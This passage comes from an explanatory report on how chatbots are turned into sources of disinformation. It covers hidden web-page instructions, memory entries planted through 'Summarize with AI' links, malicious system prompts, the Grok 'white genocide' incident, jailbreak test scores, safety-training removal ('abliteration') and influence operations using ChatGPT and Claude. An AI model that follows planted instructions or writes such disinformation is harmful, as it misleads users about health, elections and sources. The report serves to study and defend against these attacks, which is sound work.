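The NCSC's later advice is consistent with this position. In May 2026 it was one of six agencies from five countries behind the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The guidance names web search as a way for indirect prompt injections to reach a model, and recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive material.

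In August the NCSC issued interim advice on agents. According to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026), the NCSC called for sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment), human oversight and tight access controls. It also warned organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards, because attackers can bypass them.

### False notes in a chatbot's memory

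A note in a chatbot's memory can affect every later answer on its subject, whereas an instruction in a web page affects an answer only when the platform retrieves that page. Suppose a page with a hidden instruction about Tarnholm's ferries turns up in one in ten of a visitor's searches, and the model follows it half the time. If the visitor asks 20 questions about ferries, one answer will be false on average (20 × 0.1 × 0.5). A false note in the chatbot's memory is available for all 20 questions, so if it changes the answer half the time, ten answers will be false.

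Memory also gives the attacker's words more authority. Assistants save facts about the user, details of past projects and standing instructions, such as "always reply formally". Microsoft's security researchers (2026) report that an assistant treats a planted entry as one of the user's own preferences. It therefore may not screen the entry as carefully as it might screen a stranger's web page.

The researchers found companies trying to plant such entries through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button is a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. The visitor may not notice the instruction.

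Unlike an instruction hidden in a page, this one arrives as part of the user's own message, so a defence that separates the user's instructions from outside content could treat it as the user's request.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind (their article's introduction gives "over 50") from 31 companies, in links sent by email. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary on a website that tracks AI incidents, misreports this as over 50 companies. The true number of companies may well be higher than 31, since the researchers counted only links in email traffic, and free software makes the buttons easy to add to a website.

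These are attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants stored the entry, or whether any later answer changed as a result. It also describes a finance chief who spends millions on a supplier that a poisoned assistant recommended, but that example is hypothetical.

A demonstration with a fictional website gives some evidence that the method can work. The researchers clicked a link and then found the site among the assistant's saved memories. They note that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer occur in Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot. This supports the claim that companies are trying to influence assistants' memories, but gives little support to the article's warning that the reader's assistant "may already be compromised". Microsoft sells the security software that it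 suggests using to look for these links.

All 31 companies were real businesses, not hackers or scammers. Like a paid article, a planted entry may promote a good product and still mislead the user about where the advice came from. The health and finance sites in the sample are more worrying because people may act on what those sites publish.

Microsoft suggests that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may also trust comments other people leave there. A note planted by the site's owner could then make the assistant more likely to accept a false claim that someone else posts in the comments. Microsoft reports no test of this guess.

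### Chatbots set up to lie about health

A company can build its own chatbot without training a model. It can pay for access to an existing one through an application programming interface (API), which lets its software send requests to the model, and write its own system prompt. The prompt might make the model an assistant for a pharmacy, for instance, but it could also make the model lie to the pharmacy's customers.

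Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, tested this on five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Grok Beta and Llama 3.2-90B Vision. They instructed each model to give incorrect answers to health questions in a formal, authoritative and scientific tone. They asked each one ten questions, twice each, for 100 answers in total.

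Of these answers, 88 were disinformation. Four of the models gave false answers to every question both times, while Claude gave false answers in 8 of its 20 responses. The false claims included that vaccines cause autism, that HIV spreads through the air, and that garlic can replace antibiotics. Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025) reported that the answers came with fake citations attributed to real medical journals, which would make them more convincing to anyone who didn't look the articles up.

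Claude's result shows that a model can refuse some of these instructions, but 20 answers are too few for a precise rate. By the Wilson formula, Claude's 40% is compatible with an underlying rate between 22% and 61%, and the real uncertainty is larger because each question was asked twice. Even so, the gap between Claude and the other four is too wide to be due to chance. In a University of South Australia (2025) press release, the researchers call current protections "inconsistent and insufficient".

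The researchers also looked at OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish customised versions of ChatGPT. They made one that produced similar disinformation, then searched the store for published ones that already seemed to do this. RT Magazine's *AI chatbot safeguards fail to stop health disinformation* gives a disinformation rate of 97% for "publicly available GPTs in the GPT Store", but this covers only GPTs chosen because they seemed to give false answers, so it can't show how often a typical one does.

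The experiment measured whether models follow a dishonest developer's instructions, not how many such developers exist or whether users would believe the answers. All five models are now several generations old, and the rates don't carry over to the companies' own apps, where users can't write the system prompt. A developer who set up a chatbot that gives false answers would also have to attract visitors, as with any disinformation website. The chatbot's advantage over an ordinary website is that it can tailor a new answer to each visitor's question.

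### Grok and South Africa

Changing an established chatbot's system prompt affects people who already use and trust it. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, in replies to users of the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that this lasted a few hours. When a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok answered and then brought up attacks on white farmers.

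Two days later xAI, the company behind Grok, said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The company said the change, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, violated its policies and values.

Outsiders could check the replies because Grok had posted them in public. The replies fit a change to the system prompt better than the other possible causes. The behaviour began suddenly, affected questions that had nothing to do with South Africa, and stopped within hours. Propaganda in the training data wouldn't cause behaviour that started and stopped so quickly, and a search for baseball statistics would be unlikely to retrieve pages about South African farmers.

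They couldn't check who had made the change, how it was worded or whether it was really unauthorised. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, xAI didn't disclose who the person was or how they had changed the model. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that xAI also didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

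According to Grok's replies to users, its system prompt instructed it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to mention it even in unrelated answers. This account matches Grok's behaviour, but it is poor evidence of the prompt's wording, because a model can generate a false description of its prompt as easily as any other false statement.

This was an insider attack if an employee acted alone, but if somebody in charge had approved the change, Grok was doing what its operator wanted. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. If xAI's explanations are true, two such changes in about three months suggest that it controlled access to the prompt badly.

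xAI promised to monitor Grok constantly and to prevent employees from changing the prompt without a review. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Outsiders can now read the published prompts and comment on changes, but they have to trust xAI that these are the prompts Grok is actually using.

### How the three routes compare

The routes differ most in what access an attacker needs and how many people the attack can reach. The system prompt appears twice in this table because writing one for a new chatbot is much easier than altering an established product's.

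| Route | Access needed | How long it lasts | Who gets false answers | Can the user notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in a web page | Ability to publish a page or add to one | One conversation, unless the instruction also changes memory | Anyone whose question leads the platform to the page | Rarely, because browsers don't display most such text |
| Planted memory entry | A link the user clicks, or a document the assistant reads | Until somebody deletes the entry | One account per successful attempt | Yes, by checking the saved memories |
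| System prompt of the attacker's own chatbot | A developer's account | As long as the chatbot stays online | Whoever visits it | Only by checking the answers elsewhere |
| System prompt of an established chatbot | An employee's access, or an intruder's | Until the company reverses the change | Everyone who uses that version | Only if the answers look wrong or the company publishes the prompt |

A web page with a hidden instruction can affect new users for as long as it stays online, even if each gets only one false answer. *AgentSys* (2026) adds that attackers can put the same instruction on many pages, and that an innocent user sets off the attack by asking for something that leads to one of them.

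Memory is the only one of these places that users can normally inspect. Microsoft claims that people wouldn't know how to check for a planted entry or remove it, but the same article explains how to do both in Copilot's settings. It is harder for users to realise they have a reason to look, because a recommendation for a real company seems normal, and by the time it appears they may have forgotten the button they clicked weeks before.

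How long an altered system prompt lasts depends partly on how noticeable its effects are. Grok's replies drew attention because they had nothing to do with the questions. The chatbots in Modi and colleagues' experiment gave false answers only to health questions, and did so in the tone of a medical expert. A similar change to a popular chatbot might go unnoticed for much longer.

An attacker can also combine two routes by hiding an instruction in a web page that makes the assistant save a false note. Each visitor's assistant would then keep giving false answers after the page was gone. Microsoft lists this as a possible form of memory poisoning, but the campaign its researchers found relied on links that people had to click.

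## How readily does a commercial model write disinformation when a user asks for it?

How readily a chatbot writes disinformation depends mostly on which one the user picks and how they word the request. When researchers sent 90 requests for health disinformation to each of six chatbots in November 2025, Claude and ChatGPT wrote none, while the other four wrote it in 60–73% of their replies. A defence research centre found a similar spread among eight models, but it published little about its method, so its exact figures deserve caution. Real propagandists seem to get much of what they want without tricks, because most of their requests look like ordinary writing jobs.

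Here the user is the attacker and the public is the target, for example when someone asks a chatbot for a fake notice that the Tarnholm ferry has closed.

### Refusals and how users avoid them

Companies train their models on examples of requests to refuse, so a model may refuse a request in familiar wording but comply with the same request in unfamiliar wording. Most jailbreaks exploit this weakness. A fake notice that a ferry isn't running is even harder to catch, because it reads just like a real one. To refuse to write it, the model would need information that the ferry is running or would have to infer what the user intends to do with the notice.

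A user can also remove an open-weight model's safety training. One method, abliteration, edits the model's parameters so that it largely stops refusing requests. OpenAI can ban a ChatGPT account, but a company that has released an open-weight model can't see what an altered copy writes or withdraw the copy.

### The StratCom test

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom), a research and training body in Riga, has tested seven models from well-known developers and one open-weight model without its safety training. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026) reports the scores. Enkrypt AI, an AI security company, contributed to the work. NATO accredits the centre, but the centre's publications don't represent NATO's views.

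Automated loops sent each model adversarial prompts meant to draw out misinformation, harmful content (such as help with crime or weapons) or toxic language. The prompts ranged from plain requests to encoded, foreign-language and elaborately disguised ones. A model's score is its attack success rate, the share of prompts that got a reply violating policy.

| Model | Developer | Misinformation | Harmful content | Toxic language |
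|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic (US) | 5.75% | 0% | 0.91% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | 17% | 0.25% | 14.77% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI (US) | 34.25% | 3.75% | 7.73% |
| Mistral Medium | Mistral (France) | 47.25% | 11.78% | 10.91% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba (China) | 60.75% | 0.5% | 13.63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google (US) | 71.25% | 3.5% | 20.91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 74.25% | 30.5% | 4.56% |
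| "Huihui AI" | Open-weight model, safety training removed | 80% | 74.5% | 10% |

Every model did worst on misinformation, often by a wide margin. Qwen3 produced harmful content for 1 prompt in 200 but misinformation for 6 in 10. A request for help with a weapon is probably easier to recognise than a request for a news story that happens to be false, and companies may also have put more effort into preventing help with weapons.

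Removing the safety training seems to matter less for misinformation than for other content. The altered model scored 6 points above DeepSeek-R1 on misinformation, but 44 points above it on harmful content. A propagandist would gain little from an altered model if an ordinary one already complies three-quarters of the time. But Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia give no score for the original model, so readers can't calculate how much difference the alteration made.

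The altered model also failed to produce misinformation for a fifth of the prompts. Some of these failures may be refusals that survived the alteration. In other cases, the model may have misinterpreted the prompt, or the scorer may not have counted the reply. The same could be true of the other models, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a model refused.

Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia break down the misinformation scores by subject for five of the eight models:

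| Subject | Altered model | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War and conflict | 95% | 82% | 78% | 22% | 8% |
| Politics | 88% | 78% | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| Healthcare | 82% | 71% | 72% | 15% | 5% |
| Crime and public safety | 80% | 75% | 70% | 16% | 5% |
| Natural disasters | 79% | 74% | 71% | 17% | 6% |
| Finance | 78% | 73% | 70% | 18% | 6% |
| Climate change | 76% | 72% | 69% | 16% | 5% |
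| Science and technology | 75% | 70% | 68% | 14% | 4% |

All five models comply most with prompts about war, which Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia find particularly worrying for Western security. But the choice of model matters far more than the subject. Gemini's scores vary by only 10 points across subjects, while scores on war vary by 87 points across the five models. The models presumably received the same prompts, so war may rank highest for all of them because the war prompts were easier to comply with or better disguised.

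### What the StratCom report leaves out

Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia don't give the number of prompts, but it may have been 400 per model, because all eight misinformation totals are multiples of 0.25%. Claude's 5.75% would then be 23 replies and Gemini's 71.25% would be 285. Seven of the eight scores for harmful content also fit 400 prompts. The exception is Mistral's 11.78%, which matches 47 out of 399.

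If the sample size of 400 per model is right, chance explains very little of the gap between the best and worst models. The Wilson formula gives a range of about 4–8% for Claude, 67–75% for Gemini and 70–78% for DeepSeek, so Gemini and DeepSeek are too close to rank. The real uncertainty is larger if the loops sent variations of a few basic prompts, and the report doesn't say whether they did.

The subject scores are less reliable because each subject had only about 50 prompts. At that size, a score of 70% would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way, which is more than the spread between Gemini's subjects. The altered model's eight subject scores average nearly 82%, but its total is 80%, so either the subjects had different numbers of prompts or one of the figures is wrong.

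More seriously, Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia don't say whether people or a language model judged the replies, or by what rules. Their score counts replies that violate policy, but they don't say whose policy, and the companies' rules differ. They also print no sample replies. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a one-sided essay counted as misinformation, or whether a false story did if it ended with a warning that it was false.

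The report also doesn't show how often a model writes misinformation when a user simply asks for it. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia put the success rate at 12% for plain requests and 48% for the most effective kind of jailbreak. But the eight misinformation scores average 49%, which is higher than the rate for any attack type they list. The attack rates therefore probably cover all three kinds of content together, and the rate for plain requests for misinformation may be much higher than 12%.

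Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia conclude that Western models resist better than the alternatives. The five Western models had a mean misinformation score of 35%, compared with 68% for the two Chinese ones, but Google's Gemini did worse than Alibaba's Qwen3 and nearly as badly as DeepSeek-R1. Mistral's model also did much worse than OpenAI's. Only two companies, both American, had low scores, so a buyer who chose a model by its country of origin could easily pick a bad one.

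Enkrypt AI has a commercial interest in the results because it sells this kind of testing. Its marketing page, *The Imperative for a Coordinated Defense*, presents the project as a success story and includes a testimonial from Chia, one of the report's two authors. The scores may still be accurate, but an outside team can't repeat the test without the prompts and the scoring rules.

### The seven-day campaign

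Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia claim that a group of AI agents spread disinformation about heart medication for a week. The agents picked an online forum for people with health anxiety, invented people to post there, and adjusted the campaign as they went. By the seventh day, according to their report, the campaign had reached more than 85,000 users, 347 "authentic users" were repeating its claims, and searches for natural heart supplements had risen by 35% in the target groups.

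Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia do not say whether the campaign ran on real social networks or in a simulation. If it was real, somebody deliberately misled anxious patients about their heart drugs, and the report mentions no ethical review. If it was simulated, no real person repeated the claims, and the results depend on how the designers made the simulated users behave. Enkrypt AI writes that "real users" echoed the claims, which suggests a live campaign, but its page is an advertisement and changes the 347 to "350+". Until this is clear, the campaign can't be used as evidence of how many people such a system could persuade.

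The report ends by recommending that Western governments use these weaknesses themselves. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia want defence and intelligence agencies to use abliteration, "within appropriate governance frameworks", to build models for operations in adversaries' information spaces, although they call the ease of abliteration alarming and say that current rules on open-source AI do nothing meaningful to stop it.

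This recommendation affects how to read the rest, because high scores support both of the report's arguments by making the threat look urgent and the offensive tools look easy to build. A government that plans to exploit a weakness also has less reason to press developers to fix it.

### Six consumer apps

*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, 2026), published in *JMIR Infodemiology*, used fewer prompts but explains its method much better. Modi tested the public versions of six chatbots between 27 and 30 November 2025. Modi also led the 2025 experiment that used system prompts to turn models into health disinformation chatbots. In the 2026 study, the instructions came from an ordinary user and the apps kept their default safety settings.

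Modi's team sent 90 prompts to each app, each in a new conversation. They requested text supporting six false or conspiratorial claims, including that vaccines cause autism and that an alkaline diet cures cancer. In 30 prompts they asked directly, in 30 they asked the chatbot to write as a particular character, and in 30 they presented the request as fiction. Two researchers coded each reply separately and never disagreed. They counted a reply as disinformation only if it presented the false claim as fact, with no correction or disclaimer.

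| App and model | Direct request | As a character | As fiction | All 90 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 63% | 33% | 83% | 60% |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0% | 100% | 93% | 64% |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 47% | 70% | 83% | 67% |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 47% | 93% | 80% | 73% |

Gemini produced no disinformation in response to the 30 direct requests, so a tester who tried only those would have rated it as highly as Claude. But it produced disinformation every time the request involved a character. Modi attributes the difference to safeguards that respond more to a request's wording than to its substance.

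Grok doesn't fit this pattern. It wrote less disinformation when playing a character than when asked directly. The tone of a request may also affect how much disinformation a model writes, according to *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models*, an earlier paper that Modi cites.

Claude and ChatGPT had perfect scores, but users might still be able to get health disinformation out of them. By the Wilson formula, no failures in 90 attempts is compatible with an underlying failure rate of up to 4%. The prompts were in English, and the six claims are old and famous, so the companies have had years to train against them. The models might respond differently to a new falsehood, or to one in another language.

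The coding also has a small weakness. One of the two coders had submitted the prompts, so at least one coder probably knew which app had written each reply. The coding rule is so simple that this is unlikely to account for differences of 60 points.

The direct prompts came from a 2023 test by some of the same researchers, which allows a rough comparison over time. Claude produced no disinformation in either year. ChatGPT and Google's chatbot (then called Bard) produced some in 2023 but none in 2025. Copilot rejected every direct request in 2023 but complied with nearly half in 2025, even though it was using a newer model.

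### Comparing the two tests

Both tests ranked Anthropic's model first and OpenAI's second or tied with it, well ahead of Google's. The researchers used different prompts and scoring, so this agreement is better evidence than either set of scores alone. The percentages are less directly comparable than the rankings.

| | Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia | Modi |
|---|---|---|
| What they tested | Eight named models; type of access not stated | Six public apps, with their own safety controls |
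| Prompts | Apparently 400 on misinformation, many with elaborate disguises | 90 on health, with two simple disguises |
| Subjects | Eight, from war to finance | Six well-known health claims |
| Who scored the replies | Not stated | Two researchers |
| What counted | A reply that violated policy | A false claim presented as fact, without a disclaimer |
| Claude | 5.75% | 0% |
| OpenAI's model | 17% (GPT-5) | 0% (GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT), 67% (GPT-5 in Copilot) |
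| Gemini | 71.25% | 64% |

The tests also used different model versions. StratCom scored Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro had succeeded them by the time Modi's team ran its test, more than four months before StratCom published its scores. ChatGPT's zero may partly reflect a better model, but Gemini 3.0 Pro still did badly.

It may equally reflect easier prompts, since Modi's didn't include the encoded text and long, elaborate jailbreaks that StratCom's did. For Claude the two results barely conflict, because its StratCom range starts at about 4%, where its range in Modi's test ends. The difference for OpenAI's models is too large to dismiss as chance.

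A buyer can't predict from a model's score how a product built on it will behave. Microsoft's Copilot was running GPT-5, which scored 17% in the StratCom test, yet it wrote disinformation for 67% of Modi's simpler prompts. Microsoft writes its own system prompt, runs its own filters and may use a different variant of the model, any of which could have contributed to the difference.

### Election falsehoods on request

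Neither of these tests reveals much about the routine work of a disinformation campaign, which needs fake accounts, posts and replies as well as false articles. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, tested 13 models on all of these. They used no jailbreaks, because they wanted to know how far a propagandist would get by simply asking.

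The researchers wrote 2,200 prompts for two imaginary British campaigns. One spread false information about voting, such as the wrong polling date for a town. The other made up claims about members of parliament, such as that one had misused campaign funds. For each campaign, the prompts asked for the opening of a news article, profiles for fake social media accounts, posts about the news, and replies agreeing with the posts.

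Most models complied. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro explicitly refused more than 10% of the prompts for either campaign. The oldest models often failed to help even when they didn't refuse, because their replies were incoherent or missed the point. The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to sort the replies into refusals, partial refusals, incoherent text and compliance. On a sample of 100 replies they checked by hand, it was 96% accurate at identifying refusals and 86% accurate on the other categories.

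Refusals were few and uneven. The three models that refused most often were much more likely to decline when the prompt asked for a right-wing voice than a left-wing one. They also refused more often to write about women than about men, and about Labour politicians than about Conservatives. This unevenness protects some people from smears better than others and gives users a reason to think the models are politically biased.

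Llama 2 and Gemma also refused some of the 50 harmless election questions that the researchers had written for comparison. The paper's abstract says that all the models that refused malicious prompts also refused harmless ones, but its results show that Gemini 1.0 Pro refused only malicious ones.

Many of the prompts look innocent, so a high compliance rate isn't always a failure. In the researchers' templates, 200 of the 2,200 prompts are only requests for a profile of a left-wing or right-wing resident of some town, with nothing false in it. One of the invented claims about politicians is that they approved a nuclear power station. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and don't argue that a model should refuse every prompt. They think developers are unlikely to solve the problem through the model alone.

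The researchers then tested whether people could recognise the machine-written text. They showed each of 2,340 people in Britain text from one model mixed with an equal amount written by people. For 9 of the 13 models, participants labelled the machine-written text as human more than half the time. They did so 62% of the time for Llama 3 and 59% for Gemini 1.0 Pro, both higher than the rates for the human-written text shown with it. The models were less convincing on local voting arrangements, where participants labelled their text as human 44% of the time on average.

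The experiment tested whether the text passed as human, not whether readers believed it. Participants also knew that some of the text came from a machine. Social media users usually don't know this, so the participants were probably more suspicious than ordinary readers would be.

Williams and colleagues also compared the cost of producing ten articles a day for a month. A Chinese content service would charge about $4,500, at $15 an article. Generating the articles would cost about 30 cents through Gemini's programming interface, or $9 with Llama 3 on a rented computer. These figures cover only the writing, and a campaign must also get people to read the articles.

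All 13 models date from 2019 to early 2024, and the researchers didn't include Claude, so the compliance rates are weak evidence of how current products behave. The finding about requests that look harmless is more likely to still apply, because a newer model still can't tell from a request for a social media profile what the user will do with it.

### What real operations ask for

Developers publish reports on the accounts they ban, which show what propagandists request. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a refusal that made little difference. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently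 gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

The user's other documents mention locally run models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm that the police had used these models, but switching to one would be an easy way around a refusal. DeepSeek-R1 produced misinformation for 74% of the StratCom prompts.

More often, ChatGPT complied. Two later OpenAI reports, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026), describe similar requests for short comments, translations and promotional posts.

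| Operation | What ChatGPT did | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign against Takaichi | Refused to plan it; the user later asked it to edit a status report | Most posts got no response |
| Accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network | Wrote and translated posts and comments | From 57 to over 150,000 views for posts from one batch |
| Russian articles on African politics | Wrote articles and social media posts | Few followers, but African news sites published some articles |
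| Campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader held in Argentina | Wrote and translated articles and comments | Few responses, but some Argentine news sites published articles |
| Two Chinese campaigns about US technology policy | Wrote comments and made cartoons; refused some personal attacks | Little or no response |
| Russian promotion of a sham research institute | Wrote promotional posts and replies | Few views; related Telegram channels had 10,000–20,000 followers |

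Much of this text wasn't false. One of the Chinese campaigns posted comments that data centres raise household electricity bills, with links to genuine news stories. The deception was that the operators posed as ordinary Americans. In the African case, many of the articles carried the name of a scholar who doesn't appear to exist. A model that refuses only requests containing false claims would do most of this work.

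The operators also used AI for only part of the work. OpenAI examined 36 articles on the sham institute's website and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere on the internet. ChatGPT wrote the posts that advertised the articles. Copying real research presumably took less work than generating it, and it made the site look more respectable.

The Rybar case comes close to a natural experiment on what determines a post's reach. The user generated seven posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. The most viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Because the same model wrote both posts from the same prompt, the difference in views almost certainly came from the accounts.

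The Chinese police operation, by contrast, drew little engagement. By the user's own count, one unit made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. Cheaper writing doesn't help much without readers, so the cost savings that Williams and colleagues calculated matter most to groups that already have an audience.

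Greater skill with AI doesn't necessarily bring a larger audience. In *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026), Hybrid CoE, a European research centre on hybrid threats, expects China-linked groups to keep improving their use of AI while Russia lags behind. But in OpenAI's cases, the Russian operations reached more people, partly because some used established channels or got articles onto news websites.

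Propagandists have used Claude despite its strong test results. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a customer who used it to run influence campaigns for paying clients. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes influence operations among its seven kinds of misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that the misuse involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. A model that refuses to claim that vaccines cause autism can still help somebody who needs political comments in good English.

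None of these reports shows how common such use is. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic as saying that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable examples. OpenAI also has a stake in some of what it reports, since the June campaigns criticised data centres and spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. A company can report only on accounts it has caught using its own service. A group that runs an altered open-weight model on its own computers won't appear in any developer's report unless, like the Chinese user, it also asks a commercial chatbot to edit its documents.

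## How do defence organisations propose to find these weaknesses?

Defence organisations mostly propose having people or programs type requests into a chatbot and recording the bad answers. The Pentagon, the US defence department, ran such exercises in 2024 with members of the public and military medical staff. In March 2026 it asked companies to build a system that would automate much of the work. These tests can find weaknesses triggered by what a user types, but they will probably miss a false web page that an outsider has planted for the chatbot to retrieve, unless the testers plant a similar page themselves.

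### The Pentagon's medical pilot

In autumn 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) completed a red-teaming exercise on chatbots for military medicine. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI systems, ran the exercise. More than 200 participants, including clinicians and health-care analysts, compared three popular language models. They produced over 800 findings of possible biases and vulnerabilities, according to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025).

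The participants tested the models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. These tasks are a small part of the military's medical work with AI, since officials had counted over 120 active projects by January 2024.

DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* reports that the organisers invited staff who had expressed interest and told them to imitate real situations, such as asking for clinical advice, using fictional patients. They hid the models' names so that nobody's opinion of a brand would affect the results. A Pentagon spokesperson gave the same reason for not naming the models afterwards, although it no longer made much sense once the testing was over. Without the names, a military hospital can't tell whether any of the findings apply to a chatbot it uses.

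The only findings the spokesperson described were biases, including some "related to demographics". Bias can misinform people even without an attacker. If a chatbot gives a man and a woman different advice about the same symptoms without a medical reason, at least one of them gets bad advice.

The pilot's participants used fictional patient records, so they could also have tested an attack by hiding an instruction in a record, as a job applicant might in a CV, and checking whether the chatbot followed it when summarising the record. The Pentagon hasn't said whether anyone tried this.

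The Pentagon planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors and products, according to its announcement, reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. CDAO was also writing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises. Matthew Johnson, who led the pilot for CDAO, said it would help with "generating a mass of testing data" and with checking possible remedies, according to Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities*.

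A benchmark dataset is a fixed set of questions with rules for scoring the answers. To turn a finding into a benchmark question, the builders would keep the prompt that caused the bad answer, write down what a correct answer must contain, and give the prompt to every model they want to compare. But all the questions would come from prompts that led three models to give bad answers in 2024, and a newer model may fail on different ones. The benchmark would also do little to test retrieval unless the builders stored web pages or patient records alongside the questions.

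### Why 800 findings is not a failure rate

The Pentagon's announcement doesn't give the number of exchanges that participants had with the models, so outsiders can't calculate how often the models failed. If each of 200 participants had 20 exchanges, 800 findings would be 20% of the 4,000 exchanges, but if each had 100, they would be only 4%. The 800 findings also cover three models, and one of them could have accounted for most of the findings.

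Even a percentage wouldn't show how often the chatbots fail in ordinary use. The participants were looking for failures, and someone who finds a prompt that causes one will naturally try similar prompts. If 30 participants report that a chatbot gives the wrong dose for children, the organisers could count that as 30 findings or one, and they didn't explain in the announcement which rule they used. On the other hand, the participants may have missed some false answers because they sounded right.

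Measuring a failure rate requires asking every model the same known set of questions and having a rule for what counts as a failure. Civil audits of chatbots work roughly like this, but they only find failures on questions the auditors thought to ask. A crowd of clinicians can find problems nobody had thought of, so the 800 findings are most useful as a list of things to test properly, which the planned benchmark would do.

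### Paying the public to find bias

An earlier Pentagon exercise shows that a count of findings depends on the people who judge them. From 29 January to 27 February 2024, CDAO ran a "bias bounty", which paid members of the public for examples of bias in an open-source chatbot, much as companies' bug bounties pay outsiders who report security flaws. It aimed to find "unknown areas of risk" in language models, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). Participants needed no coding experience, and their pay depended on how two companies, ConductorAI and Bugcrowd, scored their findings (MilitarySpot's *CDAO launches first DoD AI bias bounty*).

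The winner, a security researcher who writes as securingdev, described the contest in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. The first 35 people to submit five valid findings qualified for a second round, where most of the prize money went to the top three. Participants typed requests that resembled military work, such as choosing people from a roster for officer training. They reported any answer that favoured or discriminated against a legally protected group.

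The judges had no agreed scheme for scoring findings and no clear guidelines on what counted as bias. They rejected some answers because the model had hedged, for example by calling women "likely" to be caretakers at home. They reproduced other findings but told the researcher, without further explanation, that the client saw no bias in them. When he asked them to correct the priority of about a dozen findings they had already scored, they reclassified those as "not applicable".

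This is one competitor's account, and he wanted the judges to accept his findings. But he won and praised the organisers for attempting something new, so he had little reason to exaggerate. If he is right, stricter or looser judges could have reached a very different total from the same answers. Audits of false claims have the same difficulty with hedged answers.

The researcher also recorded his tests to show that he could repeat them. In one test, the model picked the same three people out of five ten times in a row. He put the chance of this happening at random below 0.06%, but it is far lower. There are ten ways to choose three people out of five, so the chance that the next nine choices all match the first is (1/10)⁹, or one in a billion.

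But getting the same choice repeatedly doesn't prove that the model is biased, because a model set to low randomness will give nearly the same answer every time, fair or not. A better test, which the researcher also used, is to change one detail and keep everything else the same. If the model picks someone only when their name is a man's, the name is probably affecting the choice. Testers could study misinformation the same way, by asking a question with and without a particular web page among the search results.

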